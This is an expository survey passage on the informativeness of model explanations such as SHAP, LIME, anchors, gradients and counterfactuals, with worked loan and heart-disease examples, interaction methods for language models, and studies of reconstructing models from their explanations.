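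In this experiment, the exhaustive search began to succeed close to the calculated minimum number of queries. A Lasso regression, which penalises large coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, stood in for LIME and needed more queries. Ordinary regression on all 12 features stood in for KernelSHAP and needed the most, because it does not assume that only a few features matter. Between the minimum and the point where Lasso becomes reliable, the queries contain enough information to identify the right features, but the usual software often fails to find them. Exhaustive search is impractical for larger problems. With 1,000 features, it would have to fit a regression to each of the 8.25 trillion sets of five.

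Users can also reduce the number of bits by grouping features. Karakaya and Ercetin built an artificial model that adds up the brightness of an astronaut's face in a photograph. With 800 queries, an explanation over about 10,000 pixels did not locate the face, but one over about 60 patches did.

Most trained models always return the same output for the same input, so the "noise" comes mainly from what the formula leaves out. In the example at the start of this section, the 995 weak features act as noise for a method that looks only for the five strong ones. V/N is about 0.5, so each query supplies at most 0.29 bits and the method needs at least 146 queries.

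Interactions between features cause a worse problem. Karakaya and Ercetin removed all random noise, added effects that depend on pairs of features, and used fewer queries than there were features. The error rates of both regressions then levelled off above zero, even when the interactions were weaker than the one-feature effects. No set of one-feature effects can reproduce an interaction, so these methods work best when the model has none.

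### Additive models

An additive model has no interactions. It is a sum of components that each depend on one feature:

f(x) = g1(x(1)) + … + gd(x(d)).

For such models, Bordt and von Luxburg showed in 2023 that SHAP recovers every component exactly, apart from a constant:

Φj(x0) = gj(x0(j)) − E gj(X(j)).

This follows from the definition of SHAP values. When feature j joins a set of known features, the actual value of gj replaces its average, and no other component changes. The prediction changes by the same amount for every set, so the average over the sets is also that amount. In the loan model, the income component is 2 × income. It equals 8 for the declined applicant and 10 on average, so income's SHAP value is −2.

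The share of income therefore depends only on income, and the receiver can combine shares from different people. Suppose another applicant's savings have a share of 3. Someone with the first applicant's income and the second one's savings must then score 2, which is the average of 1 plus the income share of −2 and the savings share of 3. The model does give this score, since the second applicant has saved $60,000 and 8 + 6 − 12 = 2.

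Even so, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative over additive models with outputs between −1 and 1 whose components are trees of unlimited depth. Each SHAP value describes a component at one exact value of its feature. A deep tree could give a high output for an income of $40,000 and a low one for $40,001. Like deep trees in general, the model can therefore fit random labels by changing its components in tiny intervals around the sample points and making small corrections elsewhere to keep the SHAP values at x0 the same.

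Additivity therefore needs a second restriction when the features are continuous. If the components are straight lines, a single explanation can reveal the whole model. The slope of each line is the feature's share divided by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, which gives −2/(4 − 5) = 2 for income and −1/(2 − 3) = 1 for savings. This method fails for a feature on which the applicant is exactly average, because the share is then zero whatever the slope. Weaker restrictions also work, since the argument about SHAP in the previous section still applies if the components are increasing and the outputs are bounded.

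With yes-or-no features, additivity is enough by itself, because each component has only two values. If a fraction p of the population gives the same answer as the applicant, changing that answer lowers the score by

Φj / (1 − p).

Suppose a model is additive, 80 per cent of applicants have a job, and having one has a SHAP value of 0.1. Losing the job would then lower the score by 0.5, which is 0.1 divided by the share of applicants without a job (0.2). With ten such yes-or-no features, one SHAP explanation determines the score for all 1,024 combinations of answers, if the receiver knows how common each answer is. If the model is not additive, the same ten values do not determine most of these scores.

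Many models are not additive over the whole input space, though some are nearly additive within a limited region.

### Few interactions instead of none

Language models depend heavily on combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores and miss the double negative.

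One simplified model outputs +1 if both words are visible or both are masked, and −1 if only one is visible. Averaged over the four possible masks, neither word has an effect by itself, so the best additive approximation is zero everywhere and explains none of the variation. But if we write s = +1 for a visible word and s = −1 for a masked one, the output is the product of the two values of s.

Any function of n words that can be visible or masked is a weighted sum of such products:

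f = Σ F(T) · (product of sj over the words j in T), where the sum runs over all sets T of words.

The weights F(T) are called Fourier coefficients. A text of 1,000 words has 2^1000 of them. SPEX assumes that only a few are far from zero and that each of these involves only a few words, usually fewer than five.

The software finds the large coefficients without testing every set by choosing masks that let it calculate the sums of 256 groups of coefficients from the model's outputs. Because large coefficients are rare, many groups contain only one large coefficient. To find the set of words T that this coefficient belongs to, the software repeats the queries but reverses the masking of a fixed set of words. The group's sum changes sign if the fixed set shares an odd number of words with T and stays the same otherwise, so each repetition gives one yes-or-no clue about T.

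An error-correcting code determines which words to switch. With this code, about 5 × log2(n) signs are enough to identify any set of up to five words among n. For 1,000 words that is about 50 signs, close to the minimum of 43 bits. The software uses three groupings. When it finds a coefficient in one grouping, it subtracts that coefficient from the other two, which often leaves another large coefficient alone in its group.

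SPEX needs about 3 × 256 × 5 × log2(n) queries, or 38,000 for a text of 1,000 words. Methods that calculate every interaction separately would have to cover more than 8 trillion sets of up to five words for the same text. In practice, they can only handle about 20 features.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two collections of questions about written passages. They measured how well its approximation predicts the output for 10,000 new random masks:

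R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the approximation) / (variance of the output).

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the approximation does no better than always guessing the average output. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the outputs up to 20 per cent more faithfully than methods without interactions. For one question with 128 sentences of background text, the strongest three-sentence interaction was among the same three sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer.

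### Learning the interactions with trees

Tens of thousands of runs for one explanation can take too much computation for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical: if three words have a strong joint effect, pairs of those words usually do too. The paper examined the strongest interactions in a small sample of film reviews and captioned images. When it removed one word or image patch from an interaction, the remaining set was also among the strongest more than 80 per cent of the time.

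Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX masks random parts of the input, runs the language model, and trains a collection of small trees to predict the output from the mask. It then uses a formula to compute the trees' exact Fourier coefficients and keeps only the largest. In two of the tests, about 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the trees' accuracy.

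| Data | What the software masks | Features per input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | 256–512 | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA, questions that require several Wikipedia articles | sentences | 64–128 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| DROP, questions that require counting or arithmetic | words | 256–512 | Llama-3-8B |
| MS-COCO, photographs with captions | image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP |

On average, ProxySPEX reconstructed the outputs about 15 to 25 per cent more faithfully than a Lasso regression without interactions. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Butler and colleagues did not test inputs of 1,000 features, and for 512 words their largest budget was still about 37,000 runs. SHAP values did much worse than Lasso, with an R² below zero in some cases, though SHAP is not designed to predict outputs under random masks.

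Both methods depend on structure that a model may not have. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, the trees performed poorly when the interactions were sparse but not hierarchical. This is true of the simplified "never fails" model, where neither word changes the average output by itself, so there is no reason for a tree to split on either one first. The 80 per cent figure is limited evidence that real models are hierarchical, because it comes from two tasks and from SPEX approximations that had already reached an R² of 0.9.

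Interactions can also matter more in some parts of a model than in others. Butler and colleagues switched off attention heads, which pass information between words, in a Llama model answering history questions. Interactions between heads accounted for more of the change in accuracy in the deeper layers than in the early ones, so a list of each head's separate effect would describe the early layers better.

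Even when R² is close to 1, the explanation describes only how the output changes when someone deletes parts of one text. It does not show how the model would respond to a different review, or to the same review with one word replaced. Most random masks also delete about half the words, leaving text that people would rarely write.

### Short explanations with a measured error

If the model isn't sparse, a developer can still give a short explanation and state how inaccurate it is. Koriche and colleagues do this for models whose features are all yes-or-no answers, coded as +1 and −1. Their explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of them nonzero. It must reproduce the prediction exactly, so w · x0 = f(x0). In one of their examples, a borrower pays 8 per cent interest, and the explanation attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history.

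They measure two kinds of error on random neighbours z of x0, with all outputs scaled between −1 and 1. The fidelity error is the average of ¼(w · z − f(z))² over all neighbours, and it measures how well the weighted sum predicts the model's output. The relevance error is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x0))² over the neighbours for which w · z = w · x0, who are the people the explanation cannot distinguish from the applicant. If f outputs a label of +1 or −1, the relevance error is the share of these people who get a different decision. As long as the weights don't cancel out, these people are the ones who share the applicant's answers on the listed features, and this share is 1 minus the precision of an anchor.

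The receiver wants a low relevance error, but the fidelity error is much easier to estimate. Koriche and colleagues connect the two by proving that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error.

The number σ determines how close the neighbours are to x0. Each feature of x0 keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), independently of the others, so all k listed features keep theirs with probability (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k). When they do, the explanation predicts f(x0), and its squared error is the one used in the relevance error. In the worst case, the entire fidelity error comes from these neighbours, so dividing it by their probability gives the bound.

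| σ | Chance that each feature changes | Factor for k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3 |

With five features and a fidelity error of 0.02, the relevance error can be as high as 0.64 at σ = 0, but about 0.026 at σ = 3. The guarantee is stronger at σ = 3, but it covers a much smaller neighbourhood. If the model has 20 features, neighbours at σ = 3 differ from x0 in only about one feature on average, and 38 per cent of them are identical to x0.

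Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is extremely hard when the model is a neural network. An algorithm has to search through the possible sets of features and, for each one, count how many of the matching inputs get a different output. Koriche and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^PP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that combines a search and a count in this way. Minimising the fidelity error on a random sample avoids the counting, but the remaining search is still NP-hard. Koriche and colleagues offer two algorithms for it.

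One method uses mixed integer programming, which handles optimisation problems with yes-or-no choices, and can prove that its answer is the best for the sample. The other, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error and then moves to the nearest list of weights that has at most k non-zero entries and still gives f(x0). It is much faster, but its guarantee is weaker.

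They tested both on neural networks trained on 16 public datasets, with ten inputs from each, k = 5, σ = 1 and samples of 5,000 neighbours. Integer programming proved its answer optimal for every input with up to 69 features. With 149 features or more, it did so for only two of 60 inputs within the two-minute limit. Thresholding took less than 0.15 seconds even with 1,652 features, although it ran on a graphics processor. Its fidelity error was at most about 6 per cent higher than that of integer programming.

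The bound is weak for these classifiers. Their average fidelity errors under integer programming ranged from 0.104 to 0.224, and at σ = 1 the bound is 4.8 times the fidelity error. Even for the best dataset, the bound allows half of the matching neighbours to get a different label. For the worst, it exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. The true relevance errors can be much lower, but a useful guarantee for these models would require a smaller neighbourhood or a more accurate explanation.

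Koriche and colleagues also ran LIME and MAPLE. MAPLE fits a linear model to nearby points and uses a random forest to decide which points count as near. It does not limit the number of features, and on the largest dataset it used about 600 on average. Its explanation failed to reproduce the model's prediction at x0 in 84 per cent of cases.

LIME's explanations were limited to five features, but they did not match the model's prediction in any of the 160 cases. For seven of the 80 classification inputs, the gap was more than 1, which is enough to put the input on the wrong side of the decision threshold. LIME's fidelity error was sometimes lower, such as 0.094 against 0.104 on the COMPAS criminal-justice data. This advantage was largest where LIME missed the prediction at x0 by the most. Koriche and colleagues report that both of their algorithms, which are designed to reduce relevance error,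 consistently had less of it than LIME, and that giving LIME more samples did not close the gap.

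## Limiting the size of the model

Even a model that uses a single feature can be very complicated. A decision tree on income alone could have a million leaves, enough to match random labels on a large sample and still agree with the explanation. A tree with only a few leaves can't always do both, because it has to use some of them to agree with the explanation, which leaves fewer for other points. The cap on a polynomial's degree, discussed earlier, also limits size in this sense.

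### Counting leaves

A tree of depth K divides the inputs into at most 2^K boxes, called its leaves, so a tree of depth 2 has at most four. Suppose the bank's tree has depth 2 and uses only income, incomes are uniform between zero and $100,000, and each leaf outputs either 1 (approve) or −1 (decline). The receiver knows that the bank declines an applicant who earns $40,000. One leaf must contain this applicant, so at most three remain for other people. If the receiver then gets a weak counterfactual at $60,000, that point has a different label and must be in a second leaf, so at most two remain.

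Suppose that three sample points fall at $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the coin tosses label them "approve", "decline" and "approve". Before the counterfactual is given, a tree with cuts at $15,000, $25,000 and $35,000 can match all three labels and still decline the applicant. The counterfactual requires the tree to approve at $60,000 as well. The five labels from $10,000 to $60,000 now alternate, which takes five leaves. A tree of depth 2 has at most four, so it can match at most two of the three coin tosses.

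The average complexity over all samples of three points falls from 1 to about 0.95. With one or two sample points it stays at 1, because four leaves are enough to give the applicant, the counterfactual and each sample point its own leaf.

Günther and colleagues prove that over trees of depth at most K, with any number of features, a weak counterfactual is informative for every sample of at least 2^K − 1 points. Their proof considers samples with alternating labels that lie on the far side of x0 from the counterfactual. A tree needs every leaf to match these labels, so it puts the counterfactual in the same leaf as x0 and gives it the wrong label. Smaller samples are never enough, because a tree can give every point its own leaf by splitting only on a feature where x0 and the counterfactual differ. The minimum is therefore 3 points at depth 2, 1,023 at depth 10 and more than a million at depth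 20.

The reduction can also be tiny. In the income example with depth 3 and the minimum of seven sample points, the complexity falls only from 1 to about 0.999.

### SHAP values and anchors for shallow trees

SHAP values reveal the model's mean output. A tree of unlimited depth can always match the random labels and then use another leaf to correct this mean, but a shallow tree may have no leaf left for the correction.

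Suppose the model is a tree of depth 2, the same applicant earns $40,000, and the sample points at $38,000, $39,000 and $41,000 are labelled "decline", "approve" and "approve". Since the bank declines the applicant, the four labels in order of income are decline, approve, decline, approve. To match them, the tree must make all three of its cuts between $38,000 and $41,000. It then approves everyone above $41,000 (59 per cent of the population) and declines everyone below $38,000 (38 per cent), so its mean output is between 0.18 and 0.24. Before the explanation, a plausible tree could match all three sample labels, but none can if the SHAP value shows that the mean is 0.

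Günther and colleagues use this argument for trees of any limited depth. With several features, they also need sample points at 2^(d−1) corners around x0, so that the labels near x0 determine the output in almost all of the space on one side of x0. They state only that SHAP values are informative for all samples that are large enough, but their construction works with 2^(d−1) + 2^K − 1 points.

The same argument applies to imperfect anchors, with precision in place of the mean. Suppose the rule is "income between $20,000 and $60,000" and the bank declines 90 per cent of the people the rule covers. A tree that matches the three sample points above approves everyone in this range who earns more than $41,000. It therefore declines at most 52.5 per cent of the people in the range, so the anchor rules out this tree.

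### SHAP values on a known grid

A model that is constant on each cell of a grid known to the receiver is also limited in size. With k intervals per feature and d features, the grid has k^d cells. The earlier result that SHAP values are informative on such a grid holds for samples of at least k^d − 1 points. A sample of this size can put a point in every cell except the one that contains x0, where the receiver already knows the output. The labels then determine the output everywhere, and so the mean. If this mean differs from the one implied by the SHAP values, no remaining model can match the labels.

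Suppose a bank groups applicants by whether their income and savings are low or high, with a quarter of applicants in each of the four groups. Its model outputs 1 (approve) for applicants who are high on both and −1 (reject) for everyone else. For an applicant who is low on both, the SHAP values are −0.25 for income and −0.25 for savings. They add up to the applicant's output of −1 minus the mean output, so the mean is −0.5 and the bank must approve exactly one of the other three groups. Because the two SHAP values are equal, the bank must treat the two mixed groups alike, so the approved group is the one that is high on both, and this single explanation reveals the whole model.

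In this example, the SHAP values are informative even for a single sample point, where they lower the complexity from 0.75 to 0. The proposition's threshold of three points is therefore sufficient but not always necessary. The table compares the thresholds for ten features.

| Explanation | What the receiver knows | Sample size that is enough | With ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak counterfactual | tree of depth at most K | 2^K − 1 | 7 at depth 3 |
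| SHAP values | tree of depth at most K | 2^(d−1) + 2^K − 1 | 519 at depth 3 |
| Imperfect anchor | tree of depth at most K | 2^(d−1) + 2^K − 1 | 519 at depth 3 |
| SHAP values | known grid, k intervals per feature | k^d − 1 | 1,023 with two intervals |

### Outputs for applicants who cannot exist

The result for grids can fail if some cells contain no data, as in Günther and colleagues' earlier example with all the data on the diagonal of a square. For example, a bank might record each applicant's income twice, per month and per year. Its model outputs −1 (decline) for the half of applicants with a low income and 1 (approve) for the other half. Nobody has a low monthly income and a high yearly one, or the reverse, but the model still has outputs for these combinations, and SHAP uses them.

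If the model uses only monthly income, a declined applicant's SHAP values are −1 for monthly income and 0 for yearly income. If it uses only yearly income, the values are 0 and −1. If it declines both impossible combinations of monthly and yearly income, the values are −0.5 each. All three models make the same decision about every real applicant.

The total is −1 in each case. It concerns real applicants because it reveals the mean output, so Günther and colleagues assume that the receiver already knows the mean. How the total is divided between the two features depends entirely on inputs that never occur. On a finer grid, the receiver would still not know how the model treats people in the other diagonal cells, and the SHAP values would not help. A developer could also shift the attribution from one feature to the other without changing any real decision. The variant of SHAP that fills in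 missing features from similar people avoids these inputs and always gives each feature −0.5 here.

### How much complexity remains

All these propositions show only that the complexity falls. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) bounds how much complexity remains when the gradient is constrained. The paper addresses a different problem, in which an expert says in advance what a model's explanations should look like and the developer trains a model to comply. But its bounds also apply to a receiver who knows roughly what the model's gradients are.

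For linear models f(x) = w · x, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 and weights of length at most B, the standard upper bound on the complexity is B/√n. If the receiver knows the direction of the gradient to within an angle τ, Pukdee and colleagues multiply this bound by

p · sin τ + (1 − p)/2,

where p is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within √d · sin τ of zero. If τ is 10 degrees, the factor is 0.36 for ten features, 0.20 for 100 and 0.17 for 1,000. With many features it approaches sin τ, so halving a small angle roughly halves the bound. With few features the formula is loose. For ten features it gives 0.48 at 1 degree, which is more than at 10 degrees, although fewer models satisfy the stricter constraint.

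The second bound is for neural networks with one hidden layer of m units and total output weight at most B. The standard bound is 2BC/√n, where C measures the typical size of the inputs. If the network's gradient is within τ of a known network's gradient almost everywhere, the bound becomes

3τmC/√n.

This bound improves on the standard one only if τ is less than 2B/(3m). With 100 units and B = 10, τ must be below about 0.067, and a τ of 0.01 reduces the bound to 15 per cent of the standard one. The proof uses the fact that each unit is active on only one side of a flat boundary, so the gradient jumps where the input crosses it. If two networks have nearly the same gradient everywhere, each unit must either have a very small weight or share its boundary with a unit in the other network that has almost the same weight.

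A single local explanation does not satisfy this condition, because it gives the gradient at only one point. Pukdee and colleagues show that if a constraint holds at many randomly drawn points, it also holds approximately, on average, at new ones. The remaining error depends on the Rademacher complexity of the possible violations of the constraint, so this result also requires a limited class of models. Both bounds are upper limits, so reducing one does not prove that the complexity itself has fallen by the same proportion.

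### Recovering a model from its gradients

If each explanation rules out some models, enough of them may leave only one. For a linear model, a single gradient and a prediction are enough. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, prove that networks with one hidden layer can also be recovered exactly. They consider

f(x) = w1 · max(A1 · x, 0) + … + wh · max(Ah · x, 0),

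where each of the h hidden units has a list of input weights Ai and an output weight wi. The gradient is the sum of wiAi over the active units, so it stays constant until the input crosses one of the boundaries. It then changes by exactly wiAi or −wiAi.

The algorithm moves along a random line and looks for two points with different gradients. It repeatedly halves the distance between them until they are so close that only one boundary is likely to lie between them. The difference between the two gradients then gives the weights of the unit that creates this boundary, except for their sign. After finding all h units this way, it uses 2h predictions to work out the signs.

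The method needs on the order of h log h queries for a network with h hidden units, regardless of the number of features. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. Each query returns one prediction and 784 partial derivatives, so any method needs at least about 100 queries. With predictions alone, the minimum is in the tens of thousands. The proof assumes that no hidden unit's input weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights, which rules out networks with more hidden units than features.

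Milli and colleagues also trained copies of larger networks to reproduce the originals' predictions and gradients. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, a copy reached 95 per cent accuracy with 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries with predictions alone. For a network of the same type on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries from 10,000 to 100. For two deeper networks, the reduction was only tenfold. The copies matched the originals' accuracy but did not necessarily compute the same function. A few gradient queries can also return a lot of data, since 10 gradients for a digit picture contain at least 7,840 numbers.

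### Recovering a model from counterfactuals

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one strong counterfactual reveals the decision boundary of a linear classifier if it minimises the straight-line distance. For the declined applicant in the loan model, this counterfactual is an income of $48,000 and savings of $24,000, which are increases of $8,000 and $4,000. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle. Income rises twice as much as savings along this path, so it must have twice the weight. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so the bank approves anyone for whom 2 × income + savings is at least $120,000.

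If the distance is instead the sum of the changes in each feature, the nearest counterfactual is an income of $50,000 with the same savings, which shows only that income has at least as much weight as savings. For such distances, Otto and colleagues recover the boundary with one more counterfactual than there are features, or 11 for ten features. If the bank returns robust counterfactuals, which remain valid when the applicant slightly misses the target, recovering the boundary also takes an equal number of ordinary label queries.

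Some labels are certain even before the boundary is fully known. If the bank declines one applicant and approves another, a linear classifier must also decline anyone further along the straight line from the approved applicant through the declined one. When more decisions are known, Otto and colleagues can solve a linear optimisation problem, which takes little computation, to test whether those decisions determine the label of any given point. For linear models, this test provides a way to extract the information, which the definition of informativeness leaves out.

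*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives an algorithm for recovering decision trees and forests, which combine many trees. The algorithm starts with a box that contains every possible input and queries the model for the label of the box's centre and the nearest counterfactual inside the box. Each feature that changes in the counterfactual reveals the position of a cut. The algorithm splits the box there and repeats the process in each part. If a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it must get the same label, so the algorithm doesn't split it further. The process ends because the tree has a finite number of cuts.

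Khouna and colleagues tested this on forests trained on the COMPAS criminal-justice data.

| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Average queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

A large forest can often be replaced by a much smaller tree that makes the same decisions, so the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of nodes. These forests were also easy to attack because the data had only five features, three of them yes-or-no. In the worst case, n different cuts spread evenly over p features require on the order of (n/p)^p queries, which is ten billion for 100 cuts over ten features. The attacker must also be able to request the nearest counterfactual within a chosen box, which an ordinary explanation service might not offer.

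The guarantees are weaker for neural networks. Khouna and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Dissanayake and Dutta on models with a local Lipschitz constant. The attack guarantees a close copy but cannot certify an exact one. Computing the explanations can also be hard, as *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) shows that finding robust counterfactuals is NP-hard for ensembles of networks with the type of hidden unit that Milli and colleagues studied.

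### Explaining a confidential model

Milli and colleagues note that a company might want to keep its model secret because competitors could copy it, applicants could learn to game it, and it might reveal sensitive information about the people in its training data. Khouna and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires more transparency, and that counterfactuals are a natural way to provide it. But the explanations that help applicants can also help a competitor copy the model, and the competitor needs fewer explanations if the model is small.

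The applicant usually needs only one explanation, but a competitor may need hundreds to copy the model and wants to choose the inputs. A bank could therefore limit how many explanations each person can request. This would hinder copying a forest, unless several people pooled their explanations. It would not protect a linear model that comes with straight-line counterfactuals, because one of them is enough to copy it. The bank could instead choose counterfactuals that minimise the sum of the changes, which makes copying harder and can give the applicant a single feature to work on.

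Making explanations less exact may not protect a model from being copied. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between plain gradients and those averaged by SmoothGrad. Khouna and colleagues also tested two older attacks that train a copy on the labels and counterfactuals they collect. In most experiments, these attacks produced better copies from approximate counterfactuals than from the nearest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied and did not all lie close to the decision boundary.

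## Adding a guaranteed region to the explanation

The previous four sections made explanations informative by narrowing the hypothesis class. A developer who cannot promise that the whole model is smooth, monotone, sparse or small can leave the class broad and instead guarantee how the model behaves in a region around x0 or around a counterfactual. The explanation then includes both the region and the guarantee.

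### Why a region is informative

Suppose the receiver knows only that the model is a decision tree, of any depth, that outputs 1 or −1. Whatever random labels the sample points receive, some tree matches them all, so the complexity is 1. A perfect anchor guarantees that the model gives x0's label throughout a box containing a share q of the population. Trees consistent with the anchor can still match every random label outside the box. Inside it, they all give the same label, which matches a random label half the time, so these points contribute 0 on average. The complexity is therefore 1 − q for every sample size. An anchor that covers 5 per cent of applicants lowers it to 0.95. A weak counterfactual covers only a single point, so the complexity stays at 1.

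Günther and colleagues prove that perfect anchors with positive coverage are informative over trees of unlimited depth. They prove the same for strong counterfactuals, which guarantee a ball around x0, over these trees and over all continuous or differentiable functions. If the outputs can be any score between −1 and 1, the complexity falls by only q/2, because a model can still give someone in a "decline" region a score just below zero and so lose less when the coin's label is "approve".

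Perfect anchors can be uninformative for some function classes, although the paper claims they are informative for all of them. For the loan model with L = √5, the prediction alone guarantees that the bank declines everyone within about $8,900 of the declined applicant. A receiver who knows L therefore learns nothing from an anchor that lies within that distance.

Since practical tools usually return weak counterfactuals and imperfect anchors, someone with access to the model has to work out the region separately.

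### Gradients with a stated radius

For gradients, the added guarantee consists of a radius r and a variation bound δ such that

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ δ · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y within r of x0.

Günther and colleagues call such an explanation locally stable. The bound δ works like the smoothness constant β, but only inside the ball. Within distance r of x0, a receiver who extends the gradient in a straight line is therefore off by at most (δ/2) · ‖x − x0‖². With r = 0.3 and δ = 1, the error is at most 0.045 inside the ball, with no guarantee outside it.

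A developer who had to state r and δ for the noisy line x + 0.01 sin(1000x) could not hide how little the slope at 0 reveals. For a radius of 0.1, δ would have to be 10,000, which allows an error of up to 50 at the edge of the ball. For a radius of 0.0001, a δ of about 1,000 is enough and the error is at most 0.000005, but the receiver can see that the slope applies only to a tiny interval.

Günther and colleagues prove that locally stable gradients are informative for every r and δ and every sample size. They still assume that the receiver knows a bound on the size of the gradient everywhere, again to keep the complexity finite. This bound is unnecessary if the receiver instead knows that all outputs lie between −1 and 1. Before the explanation, some plausible model could come close to either label. Afterwards, every model that fits the explanation has outputs near f(x0) at points close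 to x0, and these can be close to at most one of the two labels.

### A card for a rejected loan applicant

Günther and colleagues, in their paper on explanation cards, express such guarantees in text for people without technical training. A card contains an ordinary explanation, the region in which it holds, and instructions for interpreting it. The provider has to work out which conclusions are valid, so the receiver doesn't have to guess. The idea follows model cards and datasheets, which document whole models and datasets.

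Their first example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The bank rejects an applicant who has no savings and advises them to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. The card then adds three pieces of information:

- The advice stays valid as long as the applicant has more than 100 marks in savings and does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference.
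- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, could lead to another rejection.
- The bank also rejects similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have saved less than 100 marks, and the same advice works for them.

The first item describes a region around the counterfactual xC, and the third a region around x0. If t is the score needed for approval, the two guarantees are

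f(x) ≥ t for every x in a box around xC,

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (xC − x0)) for every x in a box around x0.

The second guarantee implies a version of the first, because moving the whole box by xC − x0 gives a box of approved applicants around xC.

Günther and colleagues prove that, for the class of all continuous functions with outputs between 0 and 1, a counterfactual is informative if it has at least one of the two guarantees, and uninformative otherwise. The proof that one guarantee is enough works like the proof for a weak counterfactual with a known Lipschitz constant, but uses the approved box instead of the ball.

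Any continuous model that scores xC above t also approves everyone in some small box around xC, so in this sense nearly every counterfactual is stable. The receiver can use this only if the provider discloses the size of the box.

The 32-year-old applicant from the first section could use such a card. The bank might guarantee approval for anyone aged 30 to 40 with an income of at least $45,000 and a balance of at least $14,000. She could then check that she would still qualify at 34 with an income of $55,000. The German card is less complete because it includes a warning that a new job or another dependant could matter, but doesn't list which changes are safe.

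A card can also correct a reasonable but false assumption. In a second example, a tree predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The card recommends a master's degree and 32 hours. Working longer hours keeps the prediction favourable, but the guarantee does not cover higher degrees, so a reader who assumed that a doctorate would work even better might be wrong.

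### SHAP values that hold in a region

Günther and colleagues call SHAP values locally stable in a region U if, throughout U, the SHAP value of each feature j stays within εj of its value at x0. SHAP values add up to the score minus the average score, so the score anywhere in U differs from the score at x0 by at most the sum of the εj.

Suppose a heart-disease model gives a patient a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each of ten SHAP values varies by at most 0.05 in the region U. These tolerances add up to 0.5, so everyone in the region has a score of at least 0.3. Günther and colleagues prove that stable SHAP values are informative over all trees and all continuous functions with outputs between 0 and 1, provided that U has positive probability and the tolerances add up to less than f(x0) or less than 1 − f(x0). The explanation here is informative because 0.5 is less than 0.8. But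 if the model classifies patients as sick from 0.5 upwards, the doctor can't be sure that similar patients get the same label. That would require tolerances of at most 0.03 each.

The proof uses only the limit on the total score. A statement that the score varies by at most 0.5 in the region would be just as informative, without any SHAP values. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the doctor learns anything from how SHAP divides the score among features.

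### Reading a SHAP plot as the effect of a feature

A common chart, the SHAP dependence plot, shows many patients' SHAP values for age against their ages. If the values rise with age, a doctor may conclude that a patient's predicted risk would rise if the patient were older. This is correct if the model is additive, because the SHAP value for age then depends only on age. In other models, changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features, which the plot for age doesn't show.

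Günther and colleagues show that the model only has to be approximately additive in the region. They measure how much each SHAP value varies among people who share the same value of its own feature:

E[ Var( Φj(X) | X(j) ) ] ≤ ε, for X drawn from the region.

If this holds for all d features, some additive model approximates f in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

We can see why by replacing each SHAP value with its average among people with the same value of that feature. The sum of these averages, plus the model's mean output, is an additive model. It differs from f by the sum of d remainders, each with a mean square of at most ε. Squaring this sum gives d² products, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality each product averages at most ε.

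With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, each SHAP value typically differs from its average by at most 0.01. The mean squared error of the additive model is at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, so its typical error is at most 0.1. The error reaches this limit only if all ten remainders always have the same sign. If they are uncorrelated, the typical error is about 0.03. To guarantee a typical error of 0.01, ε would have to be 0.000001. Even then, some patients in the region could have much larger errors, because the guarantee applies only to the average.

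A partial converse also holds. If a model stays within η of an additive model at all the inputs SHAP uses, including the artificial ones, then the variation of each SHAP value is at most 4η². So if a developer measures a variation above 0.01, the model must differ from every additive model by more than 0.05 at one or more of those inputs.

### The heart-disease card

The second card is for a doctor who wants to check a prediction. The model adds up 100 trees of depth 3, and a positive total means "sick". This patient's total is 0.565. The software finds the 50 most similar patients in the data and uses the smallest box that contains them as the region. The region covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160 and a maximum heart rate of 120 to 202, with limits on four other features.

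For each feature, the card contains a plot of these patients' SHAP values with a fitted curve. To check whether the curve for age reflects the effect of age, the software varies each patient's age within the box and records how the prediction changes. It then shifts each resulting curve to pass through that patient's SHAP value. Two dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of these curves. For this patient the lines are close together, so the doctor can treat the plot as a rough guide to the effect of age.

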